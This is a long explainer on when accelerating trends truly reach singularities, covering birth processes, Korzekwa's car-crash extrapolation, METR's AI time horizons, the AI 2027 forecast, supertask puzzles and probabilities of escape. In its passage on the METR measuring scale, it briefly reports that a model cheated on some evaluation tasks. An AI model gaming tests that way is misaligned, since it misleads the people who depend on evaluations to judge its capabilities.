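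Ord thinks a floor is very likely in practice. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but improving the training process takes months, and developing a new method of making chips takes decades. The feedback loops that take seconds affect only a small part of what makes AI systems better, so he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes.

Growth can still be fast when doubling times have a floor. In the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and after that there is one a month. After four years, when computing speed would become infinite without the floor, it is 64 times its starting value, and after five years it is about 262,000 times that starting value. Ord expects a real explosion to take roughly this form, with rising growth rates, then a fast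 but steady exponential once generation times stop falling, and finally a plateau.

### When the intervals are random

Crashes and inventions don't arrive on a timetable. The usual model for a cumulative count with random timing is a pure birth process, in which the count rises by one at a time and the wait for the next event depends on how many there have been. Let F(k) be the event rate when the count is k. The wait then averages 1/F(k), and a theorem named after the mathematicians Feller and Lundberg settles when the count becomes infinite. As Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024), in *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns*, state it, the process produces infinitely many events in a finite time if and only if

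1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + ... is finite.

This is the same test as for fixed intervals, applied to the average waits. If the rate is proportional to the count, the average waits follow the 1/n pattern, the expected count grows exponentially and the process never explodes. If the rate is the count raised to any power above 1, the process explodes. Between these, a process with rate k log k never explodes, but one with rate k(log k)² does. *Balls-in-bins models with asymmetric feedback and reflection* (2022) gives the probability of an explosion as 1 if the sum of the average waits is finite and 0 if it isn't.

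The date remains uncertain. Suppose the rate is k² events per year, starting from k = 1. The explosion comes after 1.64 years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.04 years. Nearly all of that spread comes from the wait for the first new event, which averages a year. Later waits are so short that even an unusually long one makes little difference.

A model of invention easily meets the criterion. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), new items arise from combinations of existing ones. If no item ever disappears, the number of items becomes infinite in a finite time with probability 1. In one version, each new item multiplies the rate by a nearly constant factor, because it can join every combination that was already possible. The average waits therefore shrink almost geometrically. The model counts possible combinations but leaves out the time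 inventors need to try them. Adding a minimum generation time would remove the explosion.

Li and colleagues apply the criterion to AI. In their model, improvements arrive at random, at a rate proportional to A^ε, and each one multiplies A by some factor above 1. Explosion is certain if ε is positive and impossible otherwise, as in the version without chance. In their example, ε is 0.39 and capability initially doubles about every 4.5 months. Without randomness, A becomes infinite after 16.65 months. If each improvement raises A by 10%, their formulas give an average of 17.0 months and a standard deviation of 2.3 months. If each improvement doubles A, the average is 19.0 months and the standard deviation is 7.0 months. The date of the explosion is therefore much harder to predict when progress comes in a few large jumps than in many small ones. The uncertainty also stays a constant fraction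 of the time remaining, so even a forecaster who knows all the parameters can't predict that time with more relative precision as the date approaches.

They also find that an explosion can be certain while the expected wait for it is infinite. This happens when the exact value of ε is unknown and may be arbitrarily close to zero. Each positive value gives a finite date, but the smallest values give dates so late that the average wait is infinite.

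In these models chance can't prevent an explosion, partly because every event is a step forward. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) allows setbacks by adding random fluctuations, both up and down, to hyperbolic growth. With one choice of parameters, growth without fluctuations reached infinity after 100 periods, while some simulated runs with fluctuations had not exploded even after 200. The count of past events can't fall, but the capability or wealth that produces new events can, so the birth-process theorem guarantees an explosion only as long as F(k) keeps rising with the count.

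### An infinite rate can yield few events

In a birth process, the event rate depends on the number of events so far, but forecasts often make it depend on the date instead, by extending a rising curve to the date T at which it becomes infinite. The expected number of events is then the area under the curve, which came to only two crashes for the earlier rate of 1/√(1 − t). If the rate at date t is 10/√(T − t) events per year, the expected number of events in the last s years before T is 20√s.

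| Time left before T | Event rate, per year | Expected events still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2 | 100 |
| 1 year | 10 | 20 |
| 1 day | 191 | 1.05 |
| 1 hour | 936 | 0.21 |
| 1 second | 56,000 | 0.004 |

The rate grows past every finite number, yet the expected number of events in the last 25 years is only 100. In the final second the rate exceeds 56,000 events a year, but a second is so short that the chance of even one event is about 1 in 280.

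Such a rate can arise from feedback. If the rate grows in proportion to its own cube, it follows this curve and meets Ord's blow-up condition. If it grows in proportion to its square, it follows 1/(T − t) instead, and the area under that curve is infinite. An exponent above 1 and up to 2 produces infinitely many events before T, and an exponent above 2 produces a finite number. Stronger feedback therefore gives fewer events, because so much of the acceleration happens in the final moments that there is no time for many events. Anyone who predicts an infinite rate still has to show that the area under the curve is large enough to support the conclusion.

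### How many cars could crash

The car crash singularity passes the mathematical tests. The commenter on Korzekwa's post took the first two intervals, 155 and 27 days, and assumed that each later interval would be 27/155, or about 0.174, times the one before. These intervals add up to 155/(1 − 0.174), or 187.7 days from the first crash. The first two take 182 days, so infinitely many crashes would have to happen in the remaining 5.7 days.

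The commenter objected that Korzekwa's straight line would eventually make the intervals negative. But a straight line through the two intervals, each plotted against the date of the crash that ended it, reaches zero after the same 5.7 days. Every interval on such a line is proportional to the time left before the line reaches zero, so the intervals shrink by a constant factor. Both methods give 7 April because they are the same model.

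The nth interval is 155 × 0.174^(n − 1) days. Using the unrounded ratio 27/155, the lengths are as follows.

| Between crashes | Interval |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 155 days |
| 2 and 3 | 27 days |
| 3 and 4 | 4.7 days |
| 4 and 5 | 19.7 hours |
| 5 and 6 | 3.4 hours |
| 6 and 7 | 36 minutes |
| 7 and 8 | 6.2 minutes |
| 8 and 9 | 65 seconds |
| 9 and 10 | 11 seconds |
| 10 and 11 | 2.0 seconds |
| 11 and 12 | 0.34 seconds |
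| 67 and 68 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴³ seconds |
| 68 and 69 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds |

The first interval between crashes is 13.4 million seconds, and each later one is 0.174 times as long as the one before. By the twelfth crash, the interval is less than a second. The 68th interval is the first one shorter than the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the scale at which physicists expect present theories of space and time to break down. Only 68 crashes come before that interval. Reaching 1.47 billion crashes in the model would require intervals whose length in seconds starts with more than a billion zeros after the decimal point.

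On a real street, the minimum interval would be much longer. Suppose crashes there must be at least a minute apart, which is a low estimate because each wreck has to be cleared. The model runs unchanged up to the ninth crash, about 14 seconds before the predicted singularity, and then settles at one crash a minute. Even if every crash involved a different car, it would take about 2,800 years for 1.47 billion cars to crash. With a minimum of one second, it would take about 47 years.

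## Fitting a trend and reading off a date

The date of 7 April depends on only two intervals. If the first is a and the second is b, the intervals after the third crash form a geometric series, b²/a + b³/a² + ..., which sums to b²/(a − b). Korzekwa's straight line gives the same total because it is the same model in another form. With intervals of 155 and 27 days, the total is 729/128, or 5.7 days.

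The model has two parameters, the first interval and the ratio. Two intervals determine both exactly, so no data are left to test the model. Other two-parameter rules fit the same crashes equally well.

| Rule | Wait for the next crash | Singular date |
|---|---|---|
| Each interval is 0.174 times the last | 4.7 days | 7 April |
| The nth interval is 155/n^2.52 days | 9.7 days | 26 April |
| Intervals shrink exponentially with the date on which they end | 12.2 days | none |

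There may also be no trend. If crashes happen at random and their average rate never changes, the chance that the second interval is at most 27/155 of the first is 27/182, or about 15%. About one in seven such streets with three crashes would therefore show an acceleration at least this sharp. If the average wait instead changes by a constant factor each time, the 95% confidence interval for that factor runs from 0.0045 to 6.8. This range includes factors of 1 or more, for which the crashes aren't speeding up and there is no singular date.

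### Comparing curves and dates

With more data, a forecaster can compare a constant rate with exponential, hyperbolic and logistic curves. The forecaster should fit all four to the same data and score them with the same measure of error, including a penalty for extra parameters, because a more flexible curve can fit better just by matching noise.

Fitting the hyperbola takes one more step. The forecaster assumes a singular date T, fits the other parameters, records how good the fit is, and repeats this for many values of T. If the data support a finite date, a plot of fit quality against T peaks there. The forecast should give the range of dates around the peak that fit nearly as well, not just the best date.

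However, a peak is not enough. A quantity that doubles every year has no singularity. Suppose its values in years 0 to 4 are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Fitting the hyperbola k/(T − t) + c to these five points by least squares gives the following results.

| Assumed singular date T, in years | Share of variation the curve explains |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99.1% |
| 5.6 | 99.9% |
| 6 | 99.7% |
| 7 | 98.6% |
| 10 | 95.3% |
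| none (straight line) | 87.1% |

The hyperbola that fits best has its singularity at year 5.6 and fits almost perfectly, although the quantity never becomes infinite. The fit peaks at a particular date because the data bend upward, as any exponential does. Fitting an exponential too exposes the mistake, since it explains 100% of the variation. Waiting a year also exposes it, because the best hyperbola predicts about 51.5 for year 5 and the true value is 32. A forecaster who doesn't want to wait can fit the curves to only the early data and see which one best predicts the rest.

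Even this test covers only the period with data. Ord points out that whether a process explodes depends on its whole future course, because stronger growth later can make up for weak growth at one stage. Without a strong assumption about the curve's shape, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

### Pedersen's Tuesday

Cam Pedersen ran a search of this kind, half seriously, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026). He used five measures of AI progress: scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models; the number of tokens (pieces of text) a dollar buys; the intervals between major model releases; the share of code written by AI; and the number of papers on "emergent" behaviour in the previous 12 months. He fitted a separate hyperbola, of the form used above, to each measure.

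When Pedersen minimised the total error for all five measures, the best date was always the last one in the search range. This happens because 1/(T − t) is almost straight when T is far away, and a straight line fits noisy data well. Pedersen then searched each measure separately and accepted a date only if the fit peaked there. Only the count of papers had such a peak, on a Tuesday in 2034.

The papers were the only measure whose removal changed the date, moving it back to the edge of the search range. When a reader found errors in three of the exam scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date, to the millisecond. The series on AI-written code had two data points for two parameters, so it fitted every hyperbola perfectly, as Korzekwa's crashes did.

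The exercise shows that a date that appears to be based on five measures can depend on only one. The test compares hyperbolas only with a straight line, so it doesn't show that the number of papers is heading for infinity. An exponential would also have produced a peak. The exercise also doesn't justify the post's claim that machines are improving at a constant rate. Exam scores can't go above 100%, and Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth. The post treats 2034 as the point where the present trend must break, and the paper count as a measure of researchers' excitement.

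### METR's time horizon

A more serious candidate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has an even chance of success. If h is the horizon and t the length of a task, METR estimates the chance of success as

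p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. It usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fit the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR doesn't use a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. Without a slowdown in the data, tiny differences between the early points can lead to very different estimates of where growth will level off.

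Growth has since sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR published its latest update in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) and says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

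Forecasts also reflect the speed-up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, the length of a working week. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The old exponential therefore failed a fair test on later data, but a faster exponential could still be right.

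Doubling times of 210, 185, 135 and 110 days look a little like Korzekwa's intervals. One explanation for the faster pace, given in *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 revision, is that companies rapidly increased their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The post predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November figure, 3.6 months per doubling, shows no slowdown yet.

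The scale could also produce some of the acceleration. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes turned out to be hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A horizon between 2 and 30 minutes can double quickly even if AI is not improving any faster than before.

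The choice of tasks matters too. When METR (2026) revised the set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because the estimates for older models went down and those for recent models went up.

### The end of the measuring scale

Before the November update, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. When a model can do nearly all the tasks, it fails too few of them to show where its limit lies. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

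The fitted curve also has more influence near the limit. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, refitted the data as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which stretched it further to the right. Other reasonable curves changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. A simpler version that gave every model the same slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

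Scoring can matter even more than the choice of curve. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and Metavert reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

The November update added much longer tasks, which raised the old ceiling but didn't remove the problem. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

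Errors in the level of the horizon affect the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would shift the date when an exponential reaches any given horizon by about four months. Mistaking an exponential for a hyperbola can matter far more, because it can make the forecast infinite when it should be finite.

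### When each doubling takes less time

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, brought this choice of curve to a wide audience. The forecast behind it, by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, extended METR's trend in several ways. In one of them, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a time D, the total for all of them is

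D(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = D/(1 − 0.9) = 10D

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. In continuous form, the horizon at time t is its starting value divided by (1 − t/10D)^6.58, where D is the length of the first doubling. This solves the equation dA/dt = kA^r with r equal to about 1.15. Exponential growth has r equal to 1, so a fairly small departure from it is enough to produce a singularity.

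| Time elapsed | Growth in horizon, constant doubling time | Growth in horizon, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 2D | 4 times | 4.3 times |
| 3D | 8 times | 10 times |
| 5D | 32 times | 96 times |
| 8D | 256 times | 40,000 times |
| 9D | 512 times | 3.8 million times |
| 10D | 1,024 times | infinite |

Confidence intervals for time horizons have often extended by a factor of two in each direction. With errors that large, the two curves are hard to tell apart at 3D, and they differ only threefold halfway to the singularity. The predicted date depends heavily on how much each doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity after 20D. If each takes 1% less, it does so after 100D. With a first doubling of four months, the singularity would come after about 7 years in the first case and 33 years in the second.

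The blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast in June 2025. Titotal objected that the singular date doesn't depend on what AI can do now. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the sum, so a one-second horizon reaches infinity on the same day as a one-day horizon, provided their first doublings take equally long. Titotal also argued that the forecast gave little evidence for this curve and that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly.

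Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the forecast, but he and his colleagues kept the possibility of shrinking doubling times. Their main reason is that an AI system able to do any task people can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system arrives, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some stage. The argument is good, but it doesn't establish when the faster growth would begin or how much faster it would be.

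Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, makes nearly the same criticism of the group's newer AI Futures Model. He accepts the argument for an infinite horizon but says there is little data to set the model's parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Changing this parameter can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050. One of the model's developers agreed with nearly everything Kwa wrote and added that the parameter also allows growth slower than exponential, which could push the date back indefinitely. The developer's own settings gave 2035 with an ordinary exponential. METR (2026) mentions a METR researcher's simplified version of the model, which forecasts the near-full automation of AI research.

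The original curve in *AI 2027* has already been too fast on one measure. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported in August that OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, and a commenter replied that the accelerating *AI 2027* curve reached four hours by the end of that year. In February 2026 the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour. This is evidence against that curve, but one with a later or gentler bend would have fit these results.

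By November 2026 people disagreed about whether reality was ahead of the scenario or behind it. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) put progress several months ahead, based on METR's estimate that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026) put it behind, based on the length of tasks that models complete in real work at AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task length was 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Both could be right, since Mowshowitz compared the speed of progress and Naam compared the length of tasks.

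### Infinite on one scale, finite on another

Whether a trend has a singularity can depend on the measure chosen. Suppose an AI system's failure rate starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point a month. Its success rate rises in a straight line and reaches 100% after ten months. But the average number of tasks it attempts per failure after t months is 100/(10 − t), a hyperbola that becomes infinite at that point. Korzekwa's graph has the same structure. The intervals between crashes fall in a straight line to zero, so the crash rate, which is their reciprocal, becomes infinite.

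Ord calls this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, a physics term for one that comes from the scale rather than the thing it measures. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that different coordinates would remove it.

Ord thinks METR's time horizon could behave in the same way. Suppose a model has a constant 1% chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. Its 50% horizon is then about 69 hours, and it completes 90% of ten-hour tasks. If the chance of failing falls to 0.1%, the horizon is about 693 hours, and the model completes 99% of ten-hour tasks. If the chance falls to zero, the horizon is infinite, and the model is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's set, at any length. It could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another model might do the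 same tasks with far less computing power or solve much harder ones.

Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove an infinity, because when a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. Ord's test is whether two measures must grow without bound together. Tasks per failure and the success rate fail this test, so a singularity in the first doesn't imply one in the second. He also doubts that longer time horizons alone would drive the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, because that loop has to speed up and a time horizon measures duration, not speed.

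METR's November tests included some work that a computer can't check automatically, as it can the software tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even an infinite time horizon on the software tasks wouldn't show how well AI does this kind of work.

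## Counting: when many events must reach every object

Even if a forecast of ever more crashes is right, Korzekwa still has to get from many crashes to every car. For a fixed number of cars, his appeal to each car's finite capacity is sound and can be made exact. Let M be the number of objects and k the capacity of each, and suppose that every event involves one object. Then:

*If more than k(M − 1) events happen, every object has taken part in at least one.*

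To prove this, suppose one object took part in no events. The other M − 1 objects can each take part in at most k events, so at most k(M − 1) events happened.

Mathematicians call this kind of reasoning the pigeonhole principle. The threshold can't be any lower, because k(M − 1) events could include k for each of M − 1 objects and none for the last.

However, finite capacity also limits the number of events. M objects can take part in at most kM events, so the guarantee arrives only within the last k possible events. With 1.47 billion cars and at most three crashes per car, it arrives with crash number 4,409,999,998 out of a possible 4,410,000,000.

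| Crashes so far | Fewest cars involved | Most cars untouched |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 billion | 490 million | 980 million |
| 2.94 billion | 980 million | 490 million |
| 4.2 billion | 1.4 billion | 70 million |
| 4,409,999,997 | 1,469,999,999 | 1 |
| 4,409,999,998 | 1.47 billion | 0 |

If each crash involved a different car, 1.47 billion crashes would involve every car. But the number of crashes doesn't guarantee that every car has been in one until almost the whole fleet is wrecked.

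Korzekwa's argument therefore contradicts itself. It assumes unlimited crashes and a finite capacity for each car, but a fixed fleet can't provide both. A consistent version would assume only that at least 4,409,999,998 crashes will happen. That is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion, because the fleet could then have only two more crashes. The trend can't support this assumption either, because it must break by crash 4.41 billion, and nothing in the counting argument prevents it from breaking at the fourth.

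The result changes little if the cars differ. The guarantee still requires more crashes than the fleet's total capacity minus the capacity of its most fragile car. If one car is written off after a single crash, the guarantee holds only at the last possible crash. If every crash involves two cars, each crash uses up twice as much capacity, so the guarantee holds from crash 2,204,999,999 and the limit is 2,205,000,000.

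M includes only the objects that the events can reach. If 2,000 cars use Korzekwa's street, all 2,000 must have crashed by the 5,998th crash, but cars that never use the street need not have. The capacity k also needs a justification. Cars have a limit because crashes wear them out, but a firm that adopts one invention can usually adopt another. Without a limit, one firm could adopt every invention, so no number of inventions would guarantee that a second firm adopted any.

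### Repairs and replacements

In the comments on Korzekwa's post, someone jokingly proposed building a steel foundry under the house to collect the wrecks. If the foundry's steel went into new cars, the crashes would never have to stop for lack of cars. But there would no longer be a guarantee that crashes reach every car. A driver who got a new car after every third crash could account for 4.41 billion crashes by wrecking 1.47 billion cars in a row, while everybody else's car stayed undamaged.

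Each new car adds 1 to M and therefore k to the number of crashes needed for the guarantee. The wrecked car it replaces had been in only k crashes, so the number needed can rise as fast as the number of crashes.

Unlimited repairs have the same effect, since a car that a mechanic can always restore has no finite capacity. If repairs are limited, the guarantee holds again, but only after many more crashes. Suppose a mechanic can rebuild each car ten times, and each rebuilt car can survive as many crashes as a new one. Then k rises from 3 to 33, and both the guarantee and the limit move to about 48.5 billion crashes.

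Replacement also has to keep up with the crashes. Once the original fleet is gone, every three crashes require one new or rebuilt car, so a million crashes per second require more than 333,000 cars per second. Anyone who relies on replacements to keep the event rate growing without bound must therefore show that the supply of objects can grow without bound.

### Infinitely many objects

With infinitely many cars, the crashes can continue forever without any repairs. But finite capacity still means that infinitely many events must involve infinitely many objects. If only m objects took part, there could be at most km events.

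But events can reach infinitely many objects without reaching all of them. Suppose the cars are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first crash wrecks car 2, the second car 4, the third car 6, and so on. Infinitely many cars crash, yet no odd-numbered car ever does.

The earlier proof fails because it relies on the fleet having less capacity when one car is missing. An infinite fleet still has infinite capacity, even with half its cars missing. The mathematician David Hilbert illustrated this in a 1924 lecture, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) retells. A hotel has infinitely many rooms, all full, and a traveller arrives. The receptionist moves each guest to the next room up, which frees the first room.

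The same trick works for crashes. Suppose crash 1 was going to hit car 1, crash 2 car 2, and so on. If each crash hits the next car instead, car 1 escapes, though there are just as many crashes as before. This requires infinitely many cars, because in a finite fleet the last crash would have no next car to hit.

### The Ross-Littlewood puzzle

A well-known puzzle shows that the outcome can depend on which objects the events involve. In *A Mathematician's Miscellany* (1953), J. E. Littlewood imagined putting numbered balls into a box. At one minute to noon, balls 1 to 10 go in and ball 1 comes out. At half a minute to noon, balls 11 to 20 go in and ball 2 comes out. The pattern continues, with the time left before noon halving at each step, so infinitely many steps fit in before noon. Philosophers call such a process a supertask, a word James Thomson introduced in 1954.

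Littlewood asked how many balls are in the box at noon and answered none, because every ball comes out at some step. Ball 100, for example, goes in at the tenth step, about 0.12 seconds before noon, and comes out at the hundredth.

Sheldon Ross compared this order with another in *Axioms of Probability*, a chapter of his textbook *A First Course in Probability*, where the box is an urn. In the other order, ball 10 comes out at the first step, ball 20 at the second, ball 30 at the third, and so on. Balls whose numbers aren't multiples of 10 never come out, so the urn holds infinitely many balls at noon.

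| Steps completed | Balls in the urn | Contents if 10, 20, 30... come out | Contents if 1, 2, 3... come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1–9 | 2–10 |
| 2 | 18 | 1–9, 11–19 | 3–20 |
| 3 | 27 | 1–9, 11–19, 21–29 | 4–30 |
| 100 | 900 | 1–1,000 without the multiples of 10 | 101–1,000 |
| All (standard answer) | Depends on the order | Every ball except the multiples of 10 | None |

If each removal is an event and each ball is an object with a capacity of one, the two versions have the same objects and the same number of events, happening at the same times. The urn also holds the same number of balls after any given step. Yet the events reach every object in one version and only one in ten in the other. So even infinitely many events, happening at a rate that grows without bound, need not reach every object.

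Norton's *The Probabilistic Urn Supertask* lists several other removal orders that give different results. Always removing the lowest even-numbered ball leaves all the odd-numbered ones. Exactly 127 balls remain if the highest-numbered ball is removed at each step until the urn holds at least 127, and the 128th lowest is removed at each step after that. The 127 lowest balls stay, and every other ball left in the urn eventually becomes the 128th lowest and is removed. Ross also considered removing balls at random, which raises the separate question of how likely each ball is to escape removal.

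Norton's simplest version starts with ball 1 in the urn. Each step adds the next ball and then removes one of the two in the urn. If the lower-numbered ball is always removed, the urn holds exactly one ball after every step, but every ball is removed at some step and none is left at the end.

### Is the urn empty at noon?

No one can name a ball that remains at noon, because every numbered ball came out at some step. This is a reply to the obvious objection to Littlewood's answer, that there should be infinitely many balls at noon because their number rises from 9 to 18 to 27 and so on without limit.

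A deeper objection is that the steps before noon don't determine what is in the urn at noon. It builds on Benacerraf's (1962) discussion of a different supertask, Thomson's lamp, in *Tasks, Super-Tasks, and the Modern Eleatics*. Someone presses the lamp's button infinitely many times in two minutes, and each press turns the lamp on or off. Thomson argued that the lamp can't be on afterwards, because each time it came on it went off again, and that it can't be off, for the corresponding reason. He concluded that the task is impossible.

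Benacerraf replied that these reasons apply only to times before the two minutes are up. He imagined Aladdin and Bernard pressing the buttons of two lamps in exactly the same way. Aladdin's lamp ends up on and Bernard's ends up off, and neither outcome contradicts the instructions. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) uses the term "Benacerraf gap" for the missing link between the series and the state after it, and reports that his criticism is widely regarded as correct.

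The urn example has a gap of this kind too. The instructions give the position of every ball at every moment before noon, but not at noon itself. LSE's course notes, *Supertasks*, describe a consistent way to fill the gap, in which all the balls that have come out jump back into the urn at noon, contradicting Littlewood.

In *On some paradoxes of the infinite* (1991), Victor Allis and Teunis Koetsier accepted that Benacerraf might be right about supertasks in the abstract, but they added a principle of continuity that rules out such jumps. Ball 100 comes out at step 100 and then lies outside the urn until noon, so it must still be outside at noon. The same holds for every other ball, so the urn is empty. An older *Supertasks* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes continuity as a highly plausible physical principle, since real bodies move along continuous paths. Littlewood's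 answer therefore depends on a modest assumption about how balls move, as well as on logic.

This assumption doesn't settle every supertask. Norton explains in *Supertasks* that people ordinarily take a lamp to be in the state the last switching left it in. Thomson's lamp has no last switching before the end, so this rule doesn't determine its final state. Each ball in Littlewood's puzzle does have a last move, because it moves only twice, once in and once out. If one ball instead went in and out at every step, its position at noon would be as undetermined as the lamp's state.

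The number of balls in the urn also keeps changing right up to noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, following John Earman and John Norton, concludes that either the paths of the balls or the number of balls can be continuous, but not both. If the paths are continuous, the number grows past every finite value and then drops to zero.

An example from Hoek (2021), *Øystein vs Archimedes*, makes that drop look less strange. Suppose someone empties an infinite sack of numbered apples one at a time, faster and faster. Infinitely many apples remain after every step, but none remain once every apple has come out. Hoek concludes that a limit is an unreliable guide to how a supertask ends, and that each case needs its own analysis.

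A variant of Littlewood's puzzle shows why the paths matter more than the count. At the first step, we put in balls 1 to 9 and add a zero to the number on ball 1, making it ball 10. At the second step, we put in balls 11 to 19 and turn ball 2 into ball 20. After every step, the urn holds the same numbers as in Littlewood's version. But no ball ever comes out, so by the same principle of continuity the urn holds infinitely many balls at noon. None of them has an ordinary number, because each has had a zero added infinitely many times.

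Some philosophers deny that anyone could complete infinitely many tasks. Gwiazda (2012), in *A Proof of the Impossibility of Completing Infinitely Many Tasks*, argues that someone who does tasks one at a time can get to zero remaining tasks only from one remaining task. In a supertask, infinitely many tasks remain after each one, so there is never just one left and the person can never finish. Defenders of supertasks reply that the rule about the last task fails when there are infinitely many tasks. Gwiazda objects that they are assuming supertasks are possible, which is the point in dispute. But he, in turn, assumes that finishing requires a last task, which a supertask doesn't have. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, "complete" can mean performing a final step or performing every step, and these are equivalent only when the number of steps is finite.

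Universal involvement requires only that each ball came out of the urn at some step before noon, regardless of what is in the urn at noon. If all the steps take place, Littlewood's order meets this condition even if every ball jumps back into the urn at noon. Similarly, a car that crashed on Sunday has still been in a crash even if it is as good as new on Monday.

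## Probability: what chance each object has of escaping

When the number of crashes falls short of the counting guarantee, it is a matter of chance whether a particular car escapes. The chance depends on the car's hazard, h, which is the chance per unit of time that an object not yet involved becomes involved. Adding up the hazard over the whole period in which the object is exposed gives the cumulative hazard, H. Then:

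chance of escape = exp(−H)

We can derive this by dividing the period into very short steps. In a step of length dt, the object escapes with chance 1 − h dt, which is almost exactly exp(−h dt). To escape for the whole period, it must escape in every step, so the chances multiply and the exponents add up to −H.

| Cumulative hazard | Chance of escape |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 37% |
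| 3 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 21.1 | 1 in 1.47 billion |
| infinite | 0 |

Involvement is certain only if the cumulative hazard is infinite, because any finite cumulative hazard leaves some chance of escape. In the last finite row, one car in the whole world would still escape on average.

Suppose a car has a 1% chance of crashing each year for a century. Its cumulative hazard is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so it has about a 37% chance of escaping a crash. If the hazard stayed at 1% a year forever and the car never wore out, the car would be certain to crash eventually.

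Now suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year but halves every decade. The first decade adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard, the second 0.05, the third 0.025 and so on, for a total of 0.2. The car then has an 82% chance of never crashing, even if it stays on the road forever. A hazard that always stays above zero is therefore not enough to make a crash certain.

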